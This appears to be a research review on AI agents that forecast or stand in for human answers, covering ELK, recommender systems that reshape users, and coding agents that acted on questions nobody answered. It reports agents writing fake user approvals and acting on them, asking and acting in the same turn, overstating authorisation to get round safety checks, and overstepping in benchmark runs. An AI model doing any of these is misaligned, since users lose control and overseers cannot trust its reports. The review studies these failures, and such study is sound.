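Christiano and colleagues consider several replies, some of which try to give the reporter better examples. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened, which would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could pass by simulating a viewer who checks for every trick a human might think of, and it would still miss a trick based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people that physics, but machines may learn from training much more efficiently than people learn from explanations, so human understanding could still lag behind. People could also adopt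 the machine's own way of modelling the world, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond.

Other replies penalise the human simulator for how it works. It has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a sort of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. But if the predictor's model of the world is large and strange enough, the dictionary becomes longer than the model of human reasoning. A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether it could succeed with well-chosen training cases. They also suggest looking for inconsistencies, such as a reporter that reports tampering in one case and no tampering in a nearly identical one where it is harder to see.

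The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize for further ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same reassuring answer whether or not the diamond is there. The counterexample is a reporter that picks at random among the situations a person would consider possible.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a formal version of part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider systems that get the best possible score from their evaluator under every training condition. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such system ends up simulating the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest system or a simulator, and no one can tell which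 from the system's behaviour in training.

The title overstates the result, because the second theorem shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed, not that it is unlikely. The theorem also covers only training methods that don't distinguish between systems that perform equally well. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they mention using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to provide feedback. That could avoid the theorem by looking at more than behaviour. They also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, which removes what the 2021 report treats as a central difficulty.

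How much this matters for the purchasing agent depends on the question. The manager largely decides whether the office should have green chairs, so an accurate forecast of the manager's opinion is close to the right answer. But the manager's opinion is only evidence about whether a supplier exists, which is a question of fact. To catch this kind of error, a company needs a source of truth other than the manager, such as a record of whether the chairs arrived.

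### Changing people to fit the forecast

A system can also make its forecasts of a person more accurate by making the person easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will do this. An auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. Such shifts can be harmless or useful, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer, but they are a problem when the designer wanted better predictions of people as they are.

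A system trained only on its immediate results should have no incentive to make people more predictable later. Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of this. In one, a program has to predict two random numbers whose average is zero. Deliberately guessing high for one makes the other easier to predict in the next round. In the other test, a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round, so a program that maximises only its current score should never cooperate.

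Programs trained in the ordinary way nearly always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often began sacrificing present results for future ones, although the scoring had not changed. The second test shows why most clearly. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round and one that never does averages −0.5, so selection keeps copying the cooperators even though each learner is trained to maximise only its current reward.

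Selection among learners isn't the only possible cause. Q-learning, a standard method that uses no population, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its previous action, so it tended to be cooperating when the rewards of earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited those rewards to the current action.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. It reduced the behaviour in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training.

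They then built a toy news recommender. In this simulation, showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who see things they like come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and also made users' interests drift faster and further. The audience usually shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate, and context swapping didn't prevent it.

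Critics of social media often claim that real recommender systems make their users more predictable. The toy recommender can't support this broader claim because, as Krueger and colleagues stress, they wrote the influence on users into the simulation. They showed that a change in training can lead a system to exploit such influence more, if it exists. Some influence on individuals is plausible, since they cite research in which people found a false news story more believable after seeing it once. But a recommender's audience can also become more predictable without anyone changing, if the users who are hard to predict leave. To establish the broader claim, researchers would have to separate these two effects and then show that training had selected for influence on users.

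The purchasing agent could similarly improve its forecasts by sending the manager a long run of easy requests until approving them becomes a habit, or by no longer offering suppliers when it can't easily predict the manager's response. But finding a better supplier can also change what the manager will approve, so a rule against influencing the manager at all would forbid useful work. For a related reason, Krueger and colleagues prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, which might keep people from hearing good arguments.

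They conclude that a score describes only what a designer wants achieved, while the training method helps determine how the system achieves it. This also applies to decisions that don't look like training. A company might give each of 20 managers a slightly different version of the agent and, every month, replace the versions that forecast approvals worst with copies of those that forecast best. This would be population-based training done by hand, and a version that had worn down its manager's resistance would do well. The company could move the versions to different managers each month, which amounts to context swapping, but that remedy failed in the one test that resembled a real product.

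## Agents that acted on answers nobody gave

The purchasing agent is hypothetical, but users of real coding agents have reported similar behaviour since early 2026. Some agents carried on when a question went unanswered, others asked for permission and acted before anyone could reply, and a few wrote the user's reply themselves. Most of these reports come from one person each, and they usually show what happened but not why.

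### Questions with a time limit

Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool pauses the work and shows the user a multiple-choice question. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer's blog post, describes a session in which the agent used this tool to ask which approach the author preferred, then picked one and started work while the author was still thinking. After this had happened three times, the author found that a new feature chose an answer if the user hadn't replied within 60 seconds.

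The feature seems to have been on by default only briefly. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) lists new controls for detecting an absent user in the release of 1 July. In version 2.1.200, Anthropic made questions wait for an answer by default and left the time limit as an option. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026), published on 4 July, warns that the new default may affect how users work. The blogger ran into the problem on 9 July, after the default had changed, so was probably using an older version.

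The tool's maintainer, who posts on the forum Hacker News as Thariq, apologised there and explained the change. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long-running jobs, and the time limit was meant to help. Feedback within Anthropic had been good. Thariq wrote that the feature should have been optional from the start and listed in the changelog. Thariq hadn't built the tool as a safety gate, but accepted that some users treated it as one.

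In this case, the developer's wish to keep work moving is a documented cause, and it took effect through a product decision. Nothing in Thariq's account suggests that a model had learned to skip questions because a score rewarded speed.

The complaint behind the change was reasonable. One user who replied to Thariq had left the agent with what should have been hours of work, and came back to find it had stopped at an early question. Under the rule for asking, a fixed limit helps that user but fails the blogger. Suppose the agent's choice is right 70% of the time, and a wrong choice wastes two hours. Going ahead then loses 36 minutes on average, which is better than waiting eight hours for a user who has gone to bed, but worse than waiting another minute for a user who is at the desk. A 60-second timer makes the agent go ahead in both cases. The 70% may also be too high, because an agent that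 asks only when it is unsure will ask about the choices it is most likely to get wrong.

Users can still turn the time limit on. When it runs out, the agent proceeds with whichever option is selected in the dialog, according to Tsukuboshi (2026) in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. That option may reflect what the agent expects the user to want, or it may just be the first in the list, in which case the agent is acting on a default rather than a prediction. Tsukuboshi advises a longer limit, or none, for work that involves important decisions.

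Anthropic was still adding restrictions to Claude Code in November. Its changelog for 9 November (Anthropic, 2026) mentions an undocumented field that sets a time limit on a question. When another program runs Claude Code, the tool now rejects that program's permission answer if it sets this field. In some cloud sessions, add-on scripts can also no longer replace the user's answer before Claude reads it. Such a script could have given the agent an answer the user never chose, even without a time limit.

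The code editor Cursor had a similar feature, which also misreported timeouts to the agent. *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a June 2026 report on Cursor's forum, says that when a question panel timed out, the agent received a message that the user had skipped the questions and that it should continue with the information it had. The user who filed the report tried leaving the panel untouched, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without confirming it, and the agent received the same message each time. Cursor's staff replied that recent builds no longer skipped questions and that this user's build should have included the change. When the user showed that questions were still being skipped, the staff passed the case to their engineers.

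Cursor's message is worse than silence because it reports that the person skipped the question, and so left the choice to the agent, when they may still be typing an answer. An agent that obeys the message is acting sensibly on false information, so training it to ask more questions wouldn't help.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex can also put a time limit on its questions, according to *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026). Mercer is a pen name used by Aident, a company that sells tools for agents. When the model attaches a limit to a question, the software may choose an answer once the time is up, after 60 seconds in the cases Mercer describes. Mercer recommends instructing Codex to leave the limit out, but notes that it still appears for some users. At the end of July, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to turn the limit off. Because the model influences how long the person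 has to answer, a model trained to finish quickly could easily shorten the wait, although nobody has shown that Codex does this.

Mercer distinguishes these questions from the prompts that ask a user to approve a command or a file edit, which work through a separate mechanism. But an agent can also ask for permission in an ordinary question, and a timer treats "Which colour should the button be?" and "Shall I delete the old customer table?" the same way. That is presumably how a tool that Thariq built for convenience became a safety check for some of its users.

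### Asking and acting in the same turn

In other reports, the agent asks for permission and doesn't wait at all for an answer. *Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes Gemini 3.1 Pro doing this in Google's code editor Antigravity. The agent proposed a change, wrote "Shall I proceed?", and edited the file in the same turn, while the user was still reading the proposal. In its visible reasoning, the agent wrote that it was awaiting confirmation.

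When the user complained, the agent wrote that it had bundled the explanation with the action, and that the software carries out such actions as soon as the model generates them. This fits what the user saw, but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, because the model produces it like any other text, by writing something plausible.

This case doesn't fit the definition of substitution neatly, because the agent may not have predicted a yes. It may have included the question only because proposals usually end with one. The effect on the user is the same, and a log of the session could even look reassuring. If the purchasing agent sent the manager a request and placed the order in the same step, its records would show a request for every order.

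Some reports are harder to interpret. In *Codex get stuck while executing command*, a user describes Codex running commands in the background while its approval prompt was still open. These may have been the commands that needed approval, or others that didn't. Several people who replied to Thariq said that when they clicked on the terminal window to bring it to the front, Claude Code registered the click as choosing an option, so it was acting on real input that it had misinterpreted.

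None of these reports tests whether pressure for speed makes the behaviour more likely, but one user has pointed to a possible source of such pressure. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco investigated why Claude Code kept doing things nobody had approved. The agent produced a passage that it attributed to its system prompt, the standing instructions that come with the product. The passage says that the user can't answer questions during a task and that asking for permission "will block the work". Instructions like these would make an agent more likely to guess, as other prompts that discourage questions do. But they can't explain why an agent would ask a question and then continue without an answer.

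### Messages the model wrote for the user

In some cases, an agent writes the user's message itself. The programmer Gareth Dwyer first noticed this on 27 January 2026. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) recounts that Claude Code was told to preview a draft article and list its five worst typos or errors. It found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the draft with the mistakes. When Dwyer asked what had happened, the agent replied that the message had come from Dwyer.

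In Dwyer's other example, the agent had failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked whether to search again for the missing routes, then answered its own question, saying the results were enough. It also thanked itself and added that "I" would check the remaining routes by hand, which Dwyer had not planned to do.

Dwyer easily undid the damage in both cases. Dwyer was running the agent with its permission checks off, so it could act on the invented instruction and publish the article without approval. With the checks on, the agent might have had to ask again before publishing, through a prompt that only a person could answer.

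Dwyer later collected a more alarming case from Reddit, in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and attributed the instruction to the user. An H100 is an expensive AI chip that people often rent by the hour. Readers told Dwyer they mostly saw such mix-ups in long conversations, as the text approached the maximum length the model can handle.

Young describes a similar pattern in agents that work alone for long periods in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Young and a colleague had left Claude Code running in a loop to check periodically on the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message that began with the word "Human" and then acted on it. Some of these messages were requests to change how it monitored the training, and the agent made the change. Young saw this with two underlying models, Claude Opus 4.6 and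 4.7.

### How a model comes to write the user's part

Language models train on conversations that contain both sides, so before further training, a model will often continue a conversation by writing the user's next message. Chat software prevents this with role markers, which show who is speaking. When the model produces the marker that ends its own message, the software normally stops the model and waits for the person.

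This arrangement can break in the software or in the model. If the software attaches the user's marker to something the model wrote, as Dwyer suspected, the model will later read its own words as an instruction. Or the model might write a line in the user's voice within its own message and later mistake it for the user's, even though every marker is correct. Either error would explain why Claude was so sure that Dwyer had sent the message, so its confidence doesn't show which one occurred.

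One clue comes from a comment on Young's post. Claude had asked whether to commit some work, meaning to save it to the project's permanent record. A notice then appeared that a background task had finished, followed by "Yes, please commit" and a detailed instruction about a default setting. The user, who hadn't typed any of this, interrupted. In the transcript, the invented reply carries the symbol that Claude Code puts beside the model's output, while the user's real messages carry a different one, so the display attributed the reply correctly. This is some evidence that the model made the mistake, although what the software displays may differ from what it sends to the model.

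Similar reports from other products make it less likely that the fault lies only in Claude Code. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a post on Cursor's forum, describes fake or replayed user messages in that editor while it was running Claude Opus 4.7. The user also complained that requests triggered by these messages had used up part of a paid allowance. The fault could still lie in Claude, which both products used, but some of Dwyer's readers said they had seen similar behaviour in ChatGPT.

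The software and the model may also both contribute to these failures. According to yurukusa (2026), an independent website that tracks problems with Claude Code, when the agent runs several tools at once and one fails, the software can cancel the others and give the model empty results. In one reported case, Claude Opus 4.8 then made up both the missing output and an instruction from the user. On this account, the model fills in what would normally be there when the software returns empty results.

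Anthropic has responded to at least part of the problem by changing Claude Code's notices about background tasks, which now state that no human input has occurred. According to the release note, this prevents the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". The change matches the case in which an invented yes followed such a notice. If a notice arrives when the user would normally speak, the model may continue as though the user had spoken. The release note doesn't explain why a model writes the approval in the first place.

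These reports don't establish why the agents acted on answers nobody gave. Finding out would require the exact text that went into and came out of the model, including the markers, from a session in which this happened. Screenshots don't show the markers, and the model's own account is weak evidence.

### What models write in the user's role

An experiment from April 2026 bears on how well models can play the user. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 openly available models answer questions, then inserted the marker for a user's message and let each model continue. Another model judged whether the continuation was a genuine follow-up, meaning that it reacted to the answer as a user might. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human judges' verdicts.

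When the researchers made each model write only its most likely text, genuine follow-ups were rare. Five of the eight Qwen3.5 models produced none after a set of school mathematics problems, although the largest solved 96.8% of the problems. Models often repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. Allowing more randomness raised the rate of genuine follow-ups for some models. One mid-sized Qwen model's rate rose from 0% to 22% on the mathematics problems and from 1.5% to 36% on difficult science questions. An OpenAI model's rate stayed at 0.1% on the mathematics problems.

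The researchers also tried ending the assistant's answer with a short question, such as "What do you think?" In one example, a model had written a poem, and its continuation in the user's role was useless. With the question added, the model wrote, as the user, that the poem was great but shorter than requested. Several of the invented replies in the bug reports also came just after the agent had asked a question.

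The experiment shows that some models can write a plausible user's reply once something puts them in the user's role. The researchers supplied the marker that did this, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents take on that role unprompted. It also doesn't show how well a model can predict a particular user, and it didn't include Claude.

### Does an invented yes need a motive?

Pressure for speed might seem to explain invented approvals, since an approval appears to help an agent finish its task. A commenter on Young's post worries about a version of this, in which a model that has learned both to obey users and to cut corners could reconcile the two by inventing a user who permits the shortcut. For example, it could invent a user's agreement to skip a test, so that skipping it no longer counts as disobedience.

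The reported cases only partly fit this explanation. The invented messages ended two of Dwyer's tasks early, but changing how an agent monitors a training run doesn't obviously finish anything sooner. The approvals also have a simpler explanation. "Yes" is the most likely reply to a question like "Shall I commit this?", so a model that slips into the user's role would usually write it even if it had never been rewarded for speed.

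Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, the model was less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs, which could include files and tool results as well as user messages. It was also somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. That is worrying if the model also writes user turns itself, because an approval in one of those turns is such a claim.

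Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model and found cases where the model had worked around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related problems occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, where a completion is a single response from the model. One task can involve hundreds of completions. At a rate just under that limit, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing a problem, if the problems were spread evenly. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no goal of its own. The model therefore probably overstated permission to get the task done, under a pressure similar to the one on the purchasing agent, but this doesn't show that a reward for speed produced the behaviour.

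### AuthorizationBench

Bug reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody files one when an agent correctly waits for an answer. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to test a broader question under controlled conditions: whether agents stay within what a user has authorised.

The researchers began with 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, taken from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions the user had not authorised. They turned these cases into 44 test tasks and created 242 more by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. Every task could be completed without overstepping, but nothing in the software blocked the forbidden action.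 Four models each attempted all 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

The agents overstepped the user's limits in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, the effort setting and the harness, which is the software around the model. The harness could make a noticeable difference even when the model was the same. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

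| Runs | Share in which the agent overstepped |
|---|---|
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not consult the user before finishing | 21.6% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would cause direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would cause no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Task contained a malicious instruction | 17.6% |
| Task contained only ordinary pressure | 23.5% |

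Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under malicious instructions in otherwise matching tasks. These pressures include a vague instruction, an outdated instruction, and an urgent-looking item next to the ones the user asked about. The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping was small enough to be due to chance.

Overstepping was almost unrelated to failing at the task. In 1,209 of the 6,327 runs where the agent finished the job, it also did something the user hadn't authorised, and all of these runs would count as successes under a throughput objective.

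Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each, and such situations probably make up a small part of ordinary use. However, the benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so it may miss others.

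The 19.2% figure also doesn't measure how often agents replaced a user's answer with a prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them on its own. It may well have guessed that the user would agree. In another example, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum, and the agent posts a reply that contains sensitive code, perhaps without ever considering what the user would think. Some tasks contain a forged approval from an outsider, and an agent that falls for it believes a false answer instead of predicting one.

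### Asking goes with staying in bounds

Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Overall, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. After adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower in runs where the agent had asked, with a margin of error from 25% to 52%. Overstepping was less common in these runs for every model and harness, although for several model settings the difference was too small to rule out chance.

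Asking could help because the simulated user refuses any forbidden action that the agent proposes, so an agent that describes a plan containing one will learn that it is off limits. But the association between asking and less overstepping could have other explanations. For example, some tasks may make the limits of the user's permission more obvious, which would both prompt a question and make overstepping less likely. Adjusting for subject area doesn't remove differences between tasks in the same area. To isolate the effect of asking, researchers could require it in a random half of the runs.

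Asking may not account for the whole difference, and agents that asked still overstepped in one run out of seven. An agent can ask about the wrong thing, act before it asks, or carry on after a refusal.

The user in these tests was a language model, MiMo v2.6 Pro, which followed a near-fixed script. It replied whenever an agent contacted it and never changed its mind. Real people may be away, give inconsistent answers or tire of confirming things. Zhang and colleagues therefore want studies with real users before anyone treats the association as a benefit of asking. A second model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged whether each agent had overstepped, and it agreed with a human judge on 97 of 100 runs. In one disagreement, the user asked the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human judged that this went beyond the instruction,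 while the model classed it as useful context.

AuthorizationBench doesn't test whether pressure for speed causes overstepping, because every run had the same limits of five minutes and 35 steps. The closest of its 14 kinds of pressure makes the proper route take more steps than an unauthorised shortcut. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, which suggests that agents weren't overstepping simply because they had thought too little. But an agent can think for a long time and still have been trained to avoid waiting. The simulated user was always available, so the benchmark also leaves out the long wait for a reply that led Thariq to add a timer.

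## How predictions compare with the people they replace

An agent that fills in someone's approval does less harm if that person would have approved anyway, so it matters how often predicted answers are right. Researchers have compared predictions with real answers to permission prompts, survey questions and agents' messages during a task. Whether a prediction counts as right can depend on when the person is asked. A manager who clicks "approve" between meetings might refuse the same order after an hour's thought.

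### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Claude Code traditionally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The two percentages alone can't establish this, because careful users might also approve a far higher share of commands than plans. Most commands are safe, and a plan contains more to disagree with.

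An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, though the command would never run. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

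| | Classifier stopped the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The classifier did well here by disagreeing with people. It made the same choice as the tester in only 247 of the 1,053 cases (23%). A program that approved everything would have matched the testers 86% of the time and stopped nothing. A model trained to forecast users' clicks would learn to behave much like that program. A routine click can therefore be a poor proxy for the judgment the prompt was meant to obtain, and so can a forecast of that click. This supports Christiano's idea of predicting what people would say after careful thought, although the classifier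 wasn't trained to do that either.

The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. Anthropic sells the product. The testers had no code of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. Every planted command was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have had a perfect score. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-alarm rate for an earlier version of the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff.

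Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

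### What the classifier judges

The classifier mostly judges danger, and it applies largely the same rules to everyone. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It compares each action with a list of things to block, such as irreversible deletions, then with a list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "clean up my branches", the classifier shouldn't treat that as permission to delete a batch of them, even if this user would have agreed.

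Most of the classifier's mistakes are also about consent. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the earlier version of the classifier let 17% of them through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, one user had asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

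Some of these 52 actions were collected because an employee refused them at the time, so attentive people do catch such cases. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and doesn't recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems. The experiment with paid testers compared the classifier with people who mostly approved actions without reviewing them carefully.

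### Forecasting one user's permissions

The system in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* predicts what a particular user would decide. Study participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share certain data with certain tools, such as passport details with a travel-booking tool. The system learned from each person's earlier decisions and from those of people who had decided similarly. It correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

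Those people had said yes in 5,244 cases, so a program that always predicted yes would have been right 69% of the time. Without a record of a person's past decisions, the system did slightly worse, at 66.9%. Its accuracy rose to 77.7% when it had the person's decisions on one to four earlier requests to the assistant. When it abstained on all but the quarter of decisions where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time.

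Wrongly predicting that someone would agree to share data matters more than wrongly predicting a refusal, because in use, that error would reveal data the person wanted to keep private. The full system made this mistake in 15.2% of the cases where people had refused.

The test also left out many of the difficult cases. Participants could answer "always" or "never", or they could answer yes or no for now and have the assistant ask again next time. The researchers tested their system only on the "always" and "never" answers. In more than half of the answers, people had asked the assistant to consult them again.

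Even a correct prediction could reproduce a person's mistake. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time.

### Matching the average and missing the person

Permission decisions are yes or no, so a forecast is either right or wrong. Many surveys use scales, where a forecast can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Suppose a company has three sets of forecasts of the highest price that each of five managers would approve for an office chair.

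| | Real limit | Same figure for everyone | Right figures, wrong people | Each figure $100 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | $100 | $300 | $500 | $200 |
| Manager 2 | $200 | $300 | $100 | $300 |
| Manager 3 | $300 | $300 | $200 | $400 |
| Manager 4 | $400 | $300 | $300 | $500 |
| Manager 5 | $500 | $300 | $400 | $600 |
| Average | $300 | $300 | $300 | $400 |
| Exact matches | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

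Predicting the same figure for everyone gets the average right but is correct for only one of the five managers. The shuffled figures have the right average and spread, so a chair manufacturer studying the market couldn't tell them from the real answers, but they are wrong for every manager. An agent relying on either forecast would expect Manager 1 to approve a $250 chair, which is far above that manager's limit.

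The figures that are $100 too high get the average wrong and match no manager's real answer, but they put the managers in the right order. Researchers measure this with the correlation between forecasts and real answers, which is 1 for these figures and 0 for the shuffled ones. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore make a forecast look much better or worse than it would be in use.

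### Simulated survey respondents

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults individually. An AI first interviewed each person about their life and opinions for roughly two hours. They then completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. In the revised version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received what a person had said and predicted that person's answers to other questions. The researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely with what the model had seen.

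The participants answered the same questions again two weeks later and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. This is a useful benchmark because it shows how consistently people answer.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
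| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always choosing the most common answer, with no knowledge of the individuals, would score 59.3%. The best of these simulations scored 72.8%, about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to 79.5%. Demographics added only about one point. If the same holds at work, a purchasing agent could predict very little about what a manager will approve from the manager's age and job title alone.

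The interviews and surveys didn't help with decisions about money. In the economic games, people chose how much to share, contribute or entrust to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for every person gave a difference of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players tended more than real people to choose whatever earned them the most money. A purchasing agent also predicts decisions about money, so these results may be more relevant to it than the success with opinions.

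### Digital twins and new questions

A digital twin is a model's simulation of a particular person, built from a large amount of information about them. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) tested twins on questions that differed more from the ones used to build them. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which covered subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods and measured 164 outcomes.

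The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, which is weak. Peng and colleagues also scored accuracy by how close each answer came, so that predicting a 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale earned 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only demographics and 0.734 for the model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629, so an accuracy of "about 75%" is only about 12 percentage points better than random guessing.

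The extra information mainly helped the twins rank people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while their twins might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, but the twins' predictions correctly show which person feels less in control.

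The twins didn't predict average answers especially well either. Their average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's, so too few of them gave unusual opinions.

Some of the errors leaned toward acceptance. The twins gave more favorable answers about hiring by algorithm than the people they represented, and rated individually targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A company that used twins to predict whether people would agree to such practices would overestimate their agreement.

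The results of Park and colleagues look much better, and the questions are probably an important reason. Their interviews and surveys covered many of the same areas of life as the questions whose answers they predicted, while the twins often had to handle unfamiliar material. People tend to keep whatever option is preselected, and the twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not at all in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included the classic experiment, and the model was repeating the published result.

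The two studies also scored answers differently and used different models. Peng and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4.1 and found that several newer models did no better. Claude Opus 5.5 is more recent than any of them, so progress in models may explain some of the difference between the results. But progress alone seems to have made little difference to the interview-based simulations. Peng and colleagues report that these reached 85% of people's own consistency in the first version of Park and colleagues' study. The figures in the revised version work out at 87%, although the two versions may not have used identical questions.

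### Averages and groups

Averages are easier to predict when a model has learned from similar surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a test of a model on new questions from survey families in its training data. About 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to move to a different option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a conventional statistical model. The AI model also got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right.

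The size of those differences is harder to predict. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models people's demographics and asked them to predict those people's answers to an American survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. The models reproduced the overall distributions reasonably well, but exaggerated how much people's answers depend on the groups they belong to. For example, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but explained up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers.

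This kind of stereotyping can mislead a company even when the overall totals are right. Chen and colleagues tested whether the models could pick the group a company should target. The models chose the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. No model predicted individuals' answers better than a simple table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. On the international survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than that table. Larger models didn't solve either problem. Chen and colleagues cite Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who also found that synthetic survey answers can misrepresent variation among people and groups.

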